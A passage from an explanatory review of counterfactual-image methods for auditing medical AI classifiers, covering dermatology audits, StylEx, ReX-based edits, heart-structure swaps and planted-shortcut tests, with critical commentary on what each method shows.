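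The images were 20,260 dermoscopic photographs and 889 ordinary clinical ones. The team also measured accuracy on 282 clinical photographs that none of the classifiers could have seen in training, and no classifier did well.

The audit's findings may not apply to newer foundation models, because all five audited classifiers are convolutional networks, an older type. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* summarises a comparison on 1,117 everyday cases in which all human readers outperformed a first-generation convolutional network. A newer foundation model matched physicians with 3 to 10 years of experience, according to ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026).

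### A benign and a malignant version of each lesion

The generator redraws each photograph twice, with a target melanoma score of 0.05 in one version and 0.95 in the other. Dermatologists compare the two versions with each other rather than with the original. If the generator blurs everything, for instance, both versions are blurred, so nobody mistakes the blur for a sign of melanoma.

DeGrave's team adapted the generator that Singla's group had built for chest X-rays. Singla's discriminator receives the target score, so it can learn to reward changes that the classifier ignores. The new discriminator does not receive the score and evaluates only whether the image looks real.

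To test this change, the team trained a classifier on images without red dots, so it was unlikely to depend on them, and added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train the generator. With Singla's discriminator, the generator altered the dot when it changed the diagnosis, which would have misled anyone looking for the classifier's reasons. The generator did not alter the dot with the new discriminator.

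DeGrave concludes that every attribute that differs within a pair matters to the classifier. One test with a dot is weak support for such a general claim, because a dot in the corner is easy to separate from a lesion. At the imaginary hospital, even a discriminator with no access to scores could reject an X-ray with grain but no fluid, which would lead the generator to add fluid.

Singla's generator also lost fine hairs, which the new one keeps. Hair was one of the features that differed within the pairs, so an audit with the older generator would probably have missed it.

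### How two dermatologists labelled the differences

A pair passed screening only if the classifier put its two images on opposite sides of the decision threshold and both dermatologists found them free of serious artefacts. The team kept a lesion only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical photographs, and the team included 100 dermoscopic images to roughly match, giving 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Each dermatologist needed about half an hour for 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours for the whole set.

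The dermatologists worked independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to be malignant. For each pair, they first chose the version that looked more like melanoma. They then typed every difference they noticed and which version had more of it. After each dermatologist had reviewed 100 pairs, the team merged similar phrases into a menu, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

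For each classifier, the team linked an attribute to malignancy if the dermatologists saw more of it in the malignant version at least twice as often as they saw more of it in the benign version. The table shows the main results.

| Attribute | Version with more of it | Use in clinical practice |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Raises suspicion of melanoma |
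| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant, for all five | Raises suspicion |
| Atypical pigment network | Malignant, for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Raises suspicion |
| Blue-white veil | Malignant, most clearly for SIIM-ISIC | Specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Hair | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | Not an established sign |
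| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | Not an established sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant, in clinical images | Not an established sign |

The dermatologists noted a darker lesion in most pairs, and it was the most common difference for every classifier. The classifiers' use of the lesion largely matches clinical practice, but their use of the surrounding skin mostly does not and varies more from one classifier to another.

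The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifier about which version looked more malignant. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where agreement was worse than chance. ModelDerm had never been trained on such images, and the versions it rated more malignant tended to have paler lesions. The dermatologists didn't know which versions those were, so they had no reason to rationalize the ratings. Agreement was highest for Scanoma, even though other classifiers were more accurate, so reasoning that resembles a dermatologist's doesn't guarantee good diagnosis.

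Blinded experts can still see what they expect to see. A dermatologist who has just chosen the image more likely to show melanoma may notice the differences that justify the choice and overlook an unexpected one. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an attribute's effect but not on how often it appeared. DeGrave therefore treats the frequencies as a rough guide, and accepts that experts with other training might focus on other attributes.

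Rare features are also easy to miss. If sutures appear in 1% of photographs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

### From a pink tint to a tested cause

The team investigated the pink tint further than any other attribute. In SIIM-ISIC's dermoscopic pairs, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness 42% of the time, more than for any other classifier. They recorded it separately from erythema, a reddening of the skin itself, because the tint often covered the whole image evenly, which suggested that it came from the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

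To test this, DeGrave's team shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a formula and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker lowered DeepDerm's melanoma score and raised Scanoma's, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest average change for any tint was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's output. SIIM-ISIC had the most pairs that differed in pinkness but did not respond most strongly to colour changes, which is another reason not to treat how often an attribute differs between pairs as a measure of its importance.

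This check can catch errors from both earlier steps. The generator might have added pink only because it was also adding blood vessels, and the dermatologists might have mistaken a tint for inflamed skin. The formula changes colour without adding vessels or inflammation, so the changes in score are good evidence that the classifiers respond to colour balance. Two users who photograph the same mole under different lamps could therefore get different results.

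Few attributes can be checked this way. The team knew of no reliable way to add or remove an atypical pigment network without altering other features, so the evidence for that attribute still comes from the generated pairs.

A similar check on brightness was inconclusive. Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in the clinical pairs, and it could represent either a darker skin tone or dimmer light. The team changed the brightness of the photographs in three ways, and the results depended heavily on the method. It is therefore unclear whether any of the classifiers responds directly to skin tone. DeGrave notes that lighting could still disadvantage patients with dark skin, because camera designs often favour correct exposure of light skin.

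The generator also limits which attributes the dermatologists can find. Its design resembles CycleGAN's, which struggles with large changes of shape, so it may rarely make a lesion bigger or smaller. Size, which dermatologists do consider, is missing from the table, but that is only weak evidence that the classifiers ignore it.

### How StylEx separates attributes

In the dermatology audit, one pair of images could differ in several ways, and the dermatologists had to list the differences. StylEx tries to separate them before any expert sees the images. Lang and colleagues first train a classifier C. They then train an encoder E and a generator G based on StyleGAN2 on the same images, minimising

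L_adv + 0.1 · L_rec + 0.1 · KL(C(x), C(G(E(x))))

L_adv rewards realism and L_rec rewards similarity to the original. The last term penalizes the generator when the classifier scores the redrawn image differently from the original, which pushes the generator to keep whatever the classifier uses. Latent Shift's autoencoder had no such term, and its redrawn X-rays lost some of the signal the classifier relies on.

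The generator draws each image from 5,952 internal numbers, called style coordinates. Lang and colleagues discarded 2,048 that tended to cause coarse, unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining coordinate by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, and counted how often the classifier's output moved by more than 0.15. To pass, a coordinate usually had to move the output this much in about 10% of images from both classes, or 20% from one, and its effect had to have a consistent direction. Across the eight tasks, 42 coordinates passed.

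As with Latent Shift, the score may change without crossing the decision boundary. A single coordinate may also still control several features, such as the fluid and grain in the imaginary hospital's images, and a radiologist who saw both change would probably name the fluid.

### Fifteen attributes and a panel

One expert in each field chose which attributes the panel would discuss, keeping those whose changes were clear, not redundant and physiologically plausible. That left 15 of the 42 attributes. Selecting for plausibility risks missing shortcuts, since a shortcut may well look implausible.

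The panel had seven members for chest X-rays and eight for eye images, including clinicians, engineers, epidemiologists and a specialist in human–computer interaction. For each attribute, they watched five animated examples alongside the classifier's changing output. The clinicians described the change first, then the social scientists read their notes and added other explanations. Everyone reviewed the notes independently before discussing them together. A mixed panel brings in knowledge that two dermatologists would lack, but an early description can influence everyone who reads it.

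The table lists the 15 attributes, with the AUC of each classifier.

| Task and AUC | Change that raised the predicted probability | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs of the outer eye** | | |
| Cataract, 0.87 | Spokes spreading across the lens; dimmer red reflection from the retina | Known signs |
| Low haemoglobin, 0.79 | Less visible vessels on the white of the eye | Known sign of anaemia |
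| | Thicker, denser eyeliner | Confounding by sex and age |
| Poor blood sugar control, 0.70 | Thinner corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea | Effect of which patients are in the data |
| | Paler eyelid margin | New hypothesis: disease of the eyelid's oil glands |
| **Photographs of the retina** | | |
| Smoking, 0.71 | Wider veins | Known association |
| High blood pressure, 0.78 | Narrower small arteries | Known sign |
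| Male sex, 0.94 | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Opposite of earlier research; unexplained |
| **Chest X-rays** | | |
| Any abnormality, 0.97 | Larger left ventricle; wider centre of the chest | Known signs |
| | Darker film | Possible effect of portable scanners |
| Black race, 0.96 | More conspicuous bones | Unexplained; may reflect environment or nutrition |
| | Lower collarbones; smaller upper lungs | Likely confounders |

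The cataract signs are the most reassuring result, because clinicians already use them to diagnose cataracts. The changes in the retina's vessels are also encouraging, since nobody used them to label the training images. These results show that StylEx can find real signs, but not that it finds everything a classifier uses. The classifiers for blood sugar and smoking fell well short of the AUC of about 0.8 that Lang and colleagues had aimed for, so we may learn little about either condition from their attributes.

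The darker film is close to the imaginary hospital's shortcut, because exposure varies more on films from portable scanners. The panel suggested checking films from standing and bedridden patients separately, and the team proposes training a separate classifier for each kind. (The paper's abstract calls the dark films underexposed, but its results correctly call them overexposed.)

### Checking the panel's explanations

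Lang and colleagues checked some of these explanations, though less directly than DeGrave's team checked the pink tint. To check the one about eyeliner, they used a network that predicts sex and age as well as haemoglobin. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of both female sex and low haemoglobin. Since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a clue to the patient's sex.

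The result fits that explanation, but the check itself may have contributed to the problem. Detecting eyeliner helps a network predict sex, and a network trained to predict both sex and haemoglobin can then use eyeliner for its haemoglobin predictions too. A network trained only on haemoglobin might rely on eyeliner less. The panel suggested testing whether the association remains within each sex, which would show whether sex accounts for it.

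The corneal arcus shows why it helps to withhold the direction of an effect. Arcus becomes more common with age, and blood sugar control tends to worsen with age, so the medical experts expected a thicker arcus to go with poor control before they knew the direction. The classifier instead associated a thicker arcus with better control. Researchers who knew the dataset suggested that this was because the photographs came from a screening programme for diabetic eye disease that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation. The association reflected how patients entered the dataset, but a clinician could easily have mistaken it for biology.

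Higher collarbones lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black, the opposite of what the panel first expected. Collarbones sit higher on films from portable scanners, and the panel expected more of these films from Black patients because they have higher hospitalisation rates. In this dataset, however, 68.9% of Black patients' films had the front-to-back view typical of portable scanners, compared with 75.9% of White patients' films.

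This difference is in the right direction but is too small to explain much of the classifier's performance. Across all four recorded groups, 75.1% of films from patients who were not Black had the front-to-back view. Guessing race from the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.53, compared with the classifier's 0.96. The classifier may still use the collarbones, but it must rely mostly on other features. Lang and colleagues say a complete explanation needs further investigation.

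They present all the panel's interpretations as hypotheses and say the method was not designed to establish causes. Sometimes the experts could see a change but not describe or explain it. Such a change might be an artefact, or a real signal that has no medical name.

### Many images or one patient

Neither team offers its method for use in patient care. DeGrave describes the dermatology framework as a tool for large-scale auditing, and says that further studies would have to show whether the images help clinicians check individual decisions. Lang and colleagues warn that StylEx may not consistently explain a classifier's output for a particular image.

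Under StylEx's selection rules, an attribute can pass even if changing it barely affects the output for 90% of images. In the dermatology audit, the experts did not mention the pink tint in more than half of SIIM-ISIC's readings. A clinician who knows that a classifier is sensitive to tint still doesn't know whether tint affected the result for her patient. Averages can also hide opposite effects in different patients. DeGrave's approach does not show how attributes interact.

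DeGrave shows a harmless lesion that Scanoma had classified as melanoma. In the generated benign version, the lesion is paler and the skin around it has a more prominent net-like texture. From this pair alone, a clinician could not tell whether the texture matters to Scanoma or whether the generator added it by chance. The audit helps because the same texture appeared more often in Scanoma's benign versions across many lesions.

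In another false positive from Scanoma, the two versions differed by a darker lesion and an atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied the lesion for the same reasons. The explanation makes this error understandable but would not have helped anyone catch it.

An audit is more useful to a developer or regulator, who can act on a weakness without knowing which patients it affects. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests that the dermatology approach can easily be extended to radiology and pathology, but each classifier needed a separate generator for each kind of image. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics processor.

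The clinician can still use an audit's list of features that affect the classifier to decide what to test for her own patient. If the list includes tint, she can correct the photograph's colour balance, or take another under neutral light, and run the classifier again. A large change in the score would show that her patient's result depends on the lighting.

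## Counterfactuals built without a generative model

A clinician can learn about a classifier without a generator by correcting a photograph's colour balance and running the classifier again. Kelly and colleagues also avoid generators when they make whole counterfactual images, because they object to explaining one opaque model with another. They build the altered scan from pixel values in other patients' scans, taken from the places the classifier needed to reach a positive diagnosis.

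### Sufficient and complete explanations

The method starts by explaining positive results. Take a brain scan that the classifier f labels "tumour", and cover most of it with a fixed *masking value*, usually 0. If the classifier still outputs "tumour", the visible pixels are sufficient for that output. Write x_S for the scan x with only the pixels in a set S visible. S is a *sufficient explanation*, or minimal sufficient pixel set, if

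f(x_S) = f(x)

and no smaller set within S has this property.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, add a second condition. Let x_−S be the scan with only S covered. S is a *complete explanation* if it is sufficient, if covering it changes the output, so that

f(x_−S) ≠ f(x)

and if no smaller set within S meets both conditions.

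Suppose a scan has two bright patches, each enough for the classifier to output "tumour". Either patch alone can supply a sufficient explanation, but covering it leaves the output unchanged because the other is still visible. A complete explanation therefore has to include pixels from both patches. This requirement deals with the problem that White's group found in such images.

Sufficient sets can be fragile. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a classifier recognised a photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. It gave the same label to the sufficient set with a confidence of only 0.04, and to a complete explanation with about 0.76. In another example, a few pixels were enough for the label "ladybug", but uncovering 10 or 20 more (the paper gives both figures) changed the label to "newt". Kelly and Chockler do not claim that people find such sets easier to understand than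 other explanations.

### How ReX finds the pixels

Checking every possible set of pixels would take far too long. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a tool that finds an approximate answer. ReX cuts the image into four rectangles at random, covers them in every combination and records which combinations preserve the classifier's output.

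ReX then scores each part for its *responsibility*. In the example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient by itself scores 1, and a part that belongs to a smallest sufficient group of five scores 1/5. ReX cuts the responsible parts into smaller ones and repeats the test. It does this from 20 random starting partitions by default, averages the scores and ranks the pixels. Finally, it uncovers pixels in that order until the original output returns.

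The resulting set is sufficient but may contain a few unnecessary pixels. On everyday photographs, ReX's sets averaged 3% to 4% of the image for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 14% to 22% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. ReX needs only the classifier's output, so a hospital could use it on a commercial product without access to the underlying network.

### From "no tumour" to "tumour"

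Covering pixels is less useful when the output is "no tumour". Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025), in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*, point out that it isn't clear what an explanation should be when the classifier has detected nothing. The counterfactual method therefore borrows from positive scans. ReX first computes an explanation for every positive scan in a reference set, usually the training data. For a patient's negative scan, the software then works as follows:

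1. It finds the positive scan closest to the patient's, measured by the Euclidean distance between their pixel values.
2. It collects the pixel values inside that scan's explanation, removes duplicates and sorts them.
3. It places a small rectangle on the patient's scan, at the position of the explanation in the other scan or wherever the clinician chooses.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the closest value on the list and runs the classifier.
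5. If the output stays the same, it takes larger steps. Once the scan has moved too far from the original, it starts again with a larger rectangle.
6. When the output changes, it smooths the edges of the altered area and returns the image. If nothing works, it returns no image.

For example, suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.30 and the list contains 0.55, 0.60 and 0.80. The first step moves the pixel towards 0.55, and later steps move it towards the brighter values.

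The method trains no new model. Kelly and colleagues describe it as deterministic, which is true once the reference explanations exist. But ReX starts from random partitions, so a different random seed could produce somewhat different explanations.

They say that every change can be traced to evidence the classifier already used. This is only partly right, because sorting the values discards their positions. ReX showed that certain pixels were sufficient in their original arrangement, and the ladybug example shows how much the arrangement can matter. The edit transfers the brightness of a tumour but not its outline or texture.

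The classifier at the imaginary hospital responds to grain, a pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels. A sorted list of greys contains no such pattern, so the method could miss this shortcut. It should work better for signs that mainly involve brightness.

### Tests on brain and skin images

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on two existing classifiers. One detects tumours in MRI slices from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, and the other separates malignant from benign skin lesions. They used every test image the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly, which gave 560 brain slices and 277 skin images. The brain slices are far from independent. If they all came from the 20% of patients set aside for testing, they show only about 22 people.

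The comparison included GANterfactual and MoPaDi, as well as a naive method that pastes the explanation from the closest positive image straight onto the patient's image. The main measure was *distance-constrained success*. For an original image x, an altered image x′ and a distance limit t, it is

success = 1 if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and d(x, x′) < t, and 0 otherwise

Here d can be any distance measure. They used four, including LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two images. Identical images have a distance of 0.

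With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of brain slices at an LPIPS limit of 0.25, and on 67% of skin images at a limit of 0.48. It outperformed the other methods when the limit was low. At higher limits on the skin images, GANterfactual, MoPaDi and naive pasting with complete explanations outperformed it.

Naive pasting keeps the borrowed pixels in their original arrangement, which may be why it flipped more skin images. In the examples shown, though, it also replaced the whole lesion.

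### Why the measure favours small edits

The ranking of two methods can depend on how much change to the image the researcher allows. Suppose one method flips the model's prediction for 70% of images, always at a distance of 0.1, and another flips it for all of them at a distance of 0.4. With a distance limit of 0.25, the first scores 70% and the second scores zero. With a limit of 0.5, the first still scores 70%, but the second scores 100%.

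The new method is built to do well at low limits because it stops at the first flip and leaves almost everything outside the rectangle unchanged. A generator redraws the entire image, so small errors far from the disease add to the distance. GANterfactual is also trained to produce high-confidence images, which takes its edits well past the decision boundary. Stopping the generative edits at the first flip would make the comparison fairer.

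Kelly and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that a large enough change can always flip a classifier. They set the highest limit at the 99th percentile of the distances between different images in the dataset. When they measured distance directly from pixel values, all of GANterfactual's brain images exceeded this limit, so the altered scans were further from their originals than almost any two scans in the dataset were from each other. This result is so extreme that the generator may just have trained badly on a small dataset with its default settings.

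Other evidence suggests poor training. GANterfactual's altered images were much more alike than the originals, and Kelly and colleagues infer that it had learned to make nearly the same change to every patient's image. If so, a viewer could mistake the generator's standard change for something specific to the patient. Kelly and colleagues add that a shortcut in the classifier may have made the problem worse.

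Their own method preserved the spread of distances between patients, but this was almost guaranteed. For a distance such as the Euclidean one, altering images x and y can change the distance between them by at most the sum of the two edits:

|d(x′, y′) − d(x, y)| ≤ d(x, x′) + d(y, y′)

If both edits are small, the distance between the patients can hardly change.

A high score at a low limit doesn't show that an edit is a good explanation either, because a method that produced only adversarial changes could get the best score.

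### Is the edit faithful to the classifier?

The method is clearly better than generators at showing where the change that flipped the output took place. Apart from the smoothing, the altered scan differs from the original only inside the chosen region, so the flip must come from there. A clinician who sees a tumour the classifier missed can place the rectangle over it and see how much that area has to change before the output becomes "tumour". With most generators, she could not rule out a change elsewhere in the scan.

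It is harder to say what the classifier responded to inside the region, partly because the borrowed values depend on the masking value. *3D ReX* (Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applied ReX to a classifier that detects strokes in three-dimensional MRI. Covering parts of the brain with 0 gave explanations close to the stroke damage, while covering them with patches from a healthy brain gave explanations in other regions. Using the average intensity of the stroke scans produced no interpretable explanations.

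Masking with 0 gives the most sensible picture, but the healthy patches may have revealed that the classifier learned differences between scan collections. The stroke scans came from one collection and the healthy scans from another. Navaratnarajah and colleagues aligned all the scans to the same template to reduce such differences. They describe their evaluation as small, but their result shows that "causally relevant" means relevant compared with a particular masking value.

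The problem also occurs outside ReX and medicine. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which examines the classification of satellite and aerial images, warns that a badly chosen masking value makes a classifier behave unpredictably.

The edit also depends on the reference images, because the closest positive scan determines which values are on the list and, unless the clinician intervenes, where the edit goes. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method has fewer relevant examples to draw on if some types of disease or imaging conditions are rare in the reference set. A different distance measure could also select a different scan. The final edit is therefore one of many that might flip the classifier's decision, and not necessarily the smallest.

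Their comparison also lacks a control that would show whether the borrowed values matter. They could have moved pixels in the same rectangle towards random values, or towards values from negative scans, while keeping the edit the same size. If those edits flipped the classifier just as often, the 85% success rate would mean that the classifier is easy to disturb and that ReX's explanations contributed little.

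### Closeness or realism

Many of the edits may have no medical meaning. No clinician would expect a tumour to look like a slightly brighter rectangle in a brain scan. Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit should expose such edits, and that a realistic image could hide the evidence the classifier used. They consider the most informative image to be one close to the patient's scan that the classifier labels as diseased, whether or not a doctor would agree.

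This is a good reply to the complaint that the pictures look wrong. A developer would want to know that a small bright patch is enough to produce a diagnosis of "tumour", especially if a scanner fault can cause such patches. But adversarial changes can flip the output of accurate classifiers too, so finding one such patch does not show that the classifier relies on anything similar in images of real patients.

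A realistic counterfactual can include features that the classifier ignores, like the unnecessary fluid in the imaginary hospital example. A counterfactual that stays close to the original scan avoids most of these additions, but it may expose a weakness that no real scan would trigger. To find out whether the weakness matters, an auditor could look for real scans with a similar patch and check whether the classifier mislabels them.

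Clinicians have yet to see the images, and might struggle to interpret a patch that resembles no disease they know.

### Swapping heart structures between patients

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) also uses other patients' scans, but copies whole anatomical structures from them. Its classifier predicts high blood pressure from MRI videos of the heart. Segmentation software outlines the cavities of the left and right ventricles and the myocardium, here the muscular wall of the left ventricle. The user chooses one or more of these structures and source patients with the opposite prediction, and can filter the patients by characteristics such as age. The software copies the chosen structures into the original patient's video and runs the classifier again.

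Guo and colleagues tried every combination of structures on 100 patients, 21 of whom the classifier had labelled as having high blood pressure. They paired each of those 21 with each of the other 79 and swapped the structures in both directions, which gave 3,318 altered videos for each combination.

| Structures replaced | Videos that changed the prediction |
|---|---|
| Left ventricle cavity | 15.7% |
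| Myocardium | 0% |
| Right ventricle cavity | 14.9% |
| Left cavity and myocardium | 19.3% |
| Myocardium and right cavity | 23.0% |
| Both cavities | 14.2% |
| All three | 23.6% |

They conclude that the classifier has correctly learned to associate features of the heart with high blood pressure, but the table only modestly supports this. Even when all three structures came from a patient with the opposite prediction, 76.4% of predictions stayed the same, so much of what the classifier uses may lie elsewhere in the image. The classifier was also weak, with an AUC of 0.65.

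The result for the myocardium is the strangest, because a thickened wall is one of the first things clinicians look for in severe high blood pressure. A paediatric cardiologist, one of the two experts who evaluated the system, explained that the wall and the cavity inside it depend on each other, so replacing one without the other makes little sense. The classifier may also have ignored the wall's thickness.

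A software problem could also be responsible. The software starts copying at the centre of a structure and spreads outwards, but the wall often appears as a ring, whose centre lies in the cavity. The copying might therefore never have reached the muscle. Comparing the pixels before and after the swap would show whether it did.

As with the brain edits, a control that swaps structures between patients with the same prediction would help to interpret the other rows. It would show how many flips come from the visible joins and how many from the heart's anatomy.

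Guo and colleagues discussed the system with the cardiologist and a data scientist in three online meetings of about an hour. Both found it easier to interpret than many existing tools. The data scientist said it required less technical knowledge than Grad-CAM, and liked seeing the swaps that left the prediction unchanged as well as those that flipped it. The cardiologist wanted to try specific combinations, such as a small left ventricle with an enlarged right one. He also stressed matching patients on clinical characteristics, because factors such as weight and abdominal fat could otherwise explain the prediction.

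His main objection was that some of the hearts could not exist. One had a double wall in the right ventricle, and in another the structures were in disarray. Guo and colleagues had expected the images to be plausible because the anatomy came from real patients, and the segmentation software had recognised the swapped structures in the images they checked. Making the hearts realistic would require changing the surrounding tissue too, but then researchers could no longer attribute a change in the prediction to the swapped structure alone.

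These comments are two people's impressions of the tool. They don't show whether it would help a cardiologist predict the classifier's behaviour or notice its mistakes.

Tissue slides may suit this approach better because classifiers that use multiple instance learning already work on separate tiles, so adding or removing a tile leaves no visible join within any tile. *Explainable AI for Computational Pathology Identifies Model Limitations and Tissue Biomarkers* introduces HIPPO, which modifies slides in this way. Tests showed that classifiers for breast cancer metastasis may overlook small tumours and can be misled by tumour-free tissue. The classifiers' attention maps, which are supposed to mark important tissue, often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction.

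## Tests in which the right explanation is known

To check that a counterfactual image is faithful, we need to know which features the classifier uses, and nobody knows this for an ordinary clinical classifier. Its weights can be inspected, but they don't list the signs behind a diagnosis. Researchers often compare explanations with the regions that radiologists mark as diseased. In *Cyclic Vision-Language Manipulator*, a study of software that writes chest X-ray reports, Fang, Jin and colleagues point out that a mismatch may mean either that the software relies on irrelevant features or that the explanation method picked out the wrong ones. A match doesn't settle the question either, because the image generator may have changed the marked region even if the classifier doesn't use it.

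Some experimenters therefore build a classifier so that they know what it relies on. In a *planted-shortcut test*, they pair a marker with one diagnosis in the training images, train a classifier on them and check whether the explanation shows the marker. They also need to confirm that the classifier uses the marker, because it may not if the disease is easy to see. They can do this by measuring its accuracy on images where the marker and the disease don't match, such as healthy X-rays with the marker.

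### A black dot on the X-ray

In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023), Kumar, Fathi and colleagues put a black dot in the centre of most X-rays with pneumonia and a few healthy ones. They say that 90% of the pneumonia images had a dot, but their image counts come to 78%. They also created a more natural shortcut by selecting X-rays from CheXpert so that 91% of patients with an effusion had a medical device in the picture, compared with 9% of healthy patients.

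They trained two classifiers on each dataset, one with ordinary training and one with Group-DRO, a method for reducing bias. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which encourages a classifier to use the marker. Group-DRO treats each combination of marker and disease as a separate group, so errors on the rare combinations count for more. A CycleGAN then produced counterfactual images for each classifier.

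To measure how much these images changed the marker, Kumar's group trained another network, d, to estimate the probability that a marker is present. Their score is

|d(x) − d(x′)|

If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.10, the score is 0.85.

| | Ordinary classifier | Group-DRO classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Change in marker, dots | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Change in marker, devices | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Change in diagnosis score, dots | 0.91 | 0.96 |
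| Change in diagnosis score, devices | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The images for the ordinary classifier mainly changed the marker, as they should. The usual measures would not have shown the difference, because the images for both classifiers changed the diagnosis score by similar amounts and stayed about equally close to the originals.

However, CycleGAN also learns from real sick and healthy X-rays, in which the marker is correlated with the disease, so it could learn to draw a marker that the classifier ignores. The training images were the same for both classifiers, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.12 probably comes from the classifier. But Kumar and colleagues trained a new generator for each classifier, which could explain some of the difference.

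### One picture and four possible situations

An invented example shows why one picture is not enough. Suppose one effusion classifier relies on a white square in the corner of the X-ray, while another relies only on fluid. One generator learned from X-rays in which squares usually accompany effusions, and another learned from X-rays without squares. The table shows how often each pairing of classifier and generator adds a square when altering a healthy X-ray to show an effusion.

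| | Generator has seen squares | Generator has never seen squares |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the square | 95% | 2% |
| Classifier ignores the square | 60% | 0% |

The 60% arises because the classifier asks for fluid, and the generator has learned that squares go with fluid.

A clinician thinks it equally likely that the classifier uses the square or ignores it. If she then sees one picture with an added square, from the generator trained on images with squares, the probability that the classifier uses the square rises only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. She would learn even less from a picture without a square from the other generator, because that generator almost never draws one. The probability would fall from 50% to 49.5%.

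Changing the generator does not settle the matter either, because the squares nearly disappear for both classifiers, falling from 95% to 2% for one and from 60% to 0% for the other. Swapping the classifier while keeping the generator that has seen squares is more informative, because the rate falls from 95% to 60% and only the classifier has changed, so it must account for the 35-point difference. The same swap with the other generator changes the rate by only 2 points, so the test works only if the generator can draw the shortcut.

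A hospital could use this design to audit its own classifier. It would train a comparison classifier on X-rays in which squares are equally common with and without effusions, then use the same generator to make pictures for both classifiers. If squares appeared in about 60% of the pictures for the hospital's classifier, as they do for the comparison classifier, they would be little evidence of how the hospital's classifier reasons.

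### Keeping the generator or the pictures fixed

This swap is possible only if the generator is trained without the classifier, as with Latent Shift's autoencoder or a diffusion model that a classifier guides after training. Singla's generator would need retraining for every classifier. Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by using no generator, but the effects of the search remain.

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, keep even the pictures fixed. Their method, FastDiME, can change a suspected shortcut, for instance by removing a pacemaker, while leaving the disease alone. A separate classifier that recognises pacemakers guides the diffusion model, so the diagnostic classifier has no influence on the picture. To protect the rest of the image, the method combines the edited image x_edit with the original x:

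x′ = M · x_edit + (1 − M) · x

The mask M is 1 where the edit makes a clear difference and 0 elsewhere. The method calculates it automatically.

To validate the approach, Weng's group studies shortcuts such as pacemakers, chest drains and the ruler marks in photographs of skin lesions. The group builds three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contain the shortcut, trains a classifier on each, and runs all three classifiers on the same original and edited images. Because the images are identical, they cannot explain why the edit would change predictions more in classifiers trained with a stronger link between shortcut and disease. The classifier trained on the balanced 50% set gains little from using the shortcut, so the change in its predictions roughly indicates the effect of the editing itself.

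Editing the same patient's image avoids a problem with comparing accuracy on patients with and without pacemakers. That comparison would be easier, but Weng and colleagues note that the two groups may differ in other ways.

The RadCF experiment on X-ray view has the same structure, with ten classifiers and one generator. The results also depend on how reliably the generator makes the requested change. When Xing and colleagues adapted RadCF to BRAX, another chest X-ray dataset, its edits to medical devices produced the requested result in 72.9% of cases, according to a device classifier. If the generator fails to remove a device, the diagnostic classifier will seem to rely on devices less than it does.

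These experiments measure how much the classifier relies on a shortcut without using an explanation method, so their results can provide the known answer needed to check one. If flipping the view changes many diagnoses but a method's counterfactual images never change the view, the method has missed something the classifier uses.

Fang and colleagues instead keep the explained model fixed and change the reports the generator learns from. They trained one generator on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and another on the same kind of X-rays paired with the model's own reports. In their example, the model had reported an enlarged heart that the radiologist had not. The generator trained on radiologists' reports exaggerated the heart when it redrew the X-ray, and made unnecessary changes when asked to remove the finding. The generator trained on the model's reports made a smaller, more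 precise change.

That result makes sense because training on the second set of reports teaches the generator how the software uses the term "enlarged heart". But the generator could also learn anything else that tends to accompany the term, such as a pacemaker. Fang and colleagues run the software again on the edited X-ray to check that its report changes as intended. This tests validity but does not show which part of the edit changed the report.

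### One classifier with two explanations

The search procedure can also determine whether a shortcut appears. In *DeCoDEx*, Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained an effusion classifier on X-rays in which a black dot usually accompanied the disease. The table shows the share of test X-rays that the classifier labelled "effusion", calculated from their accuracy figures.

| | Dot | No dot |
|---|---|---|
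| Patient has an effusion | 97% | 2.2% |
| Patient is healthy | 92% | 0% |

The dot raises the share by 92 to 95 percentage points, whereas an actual effusion raises it by only 2 to 5. A faithful counterfactual image for this classifier should therefore add or remove the dot.

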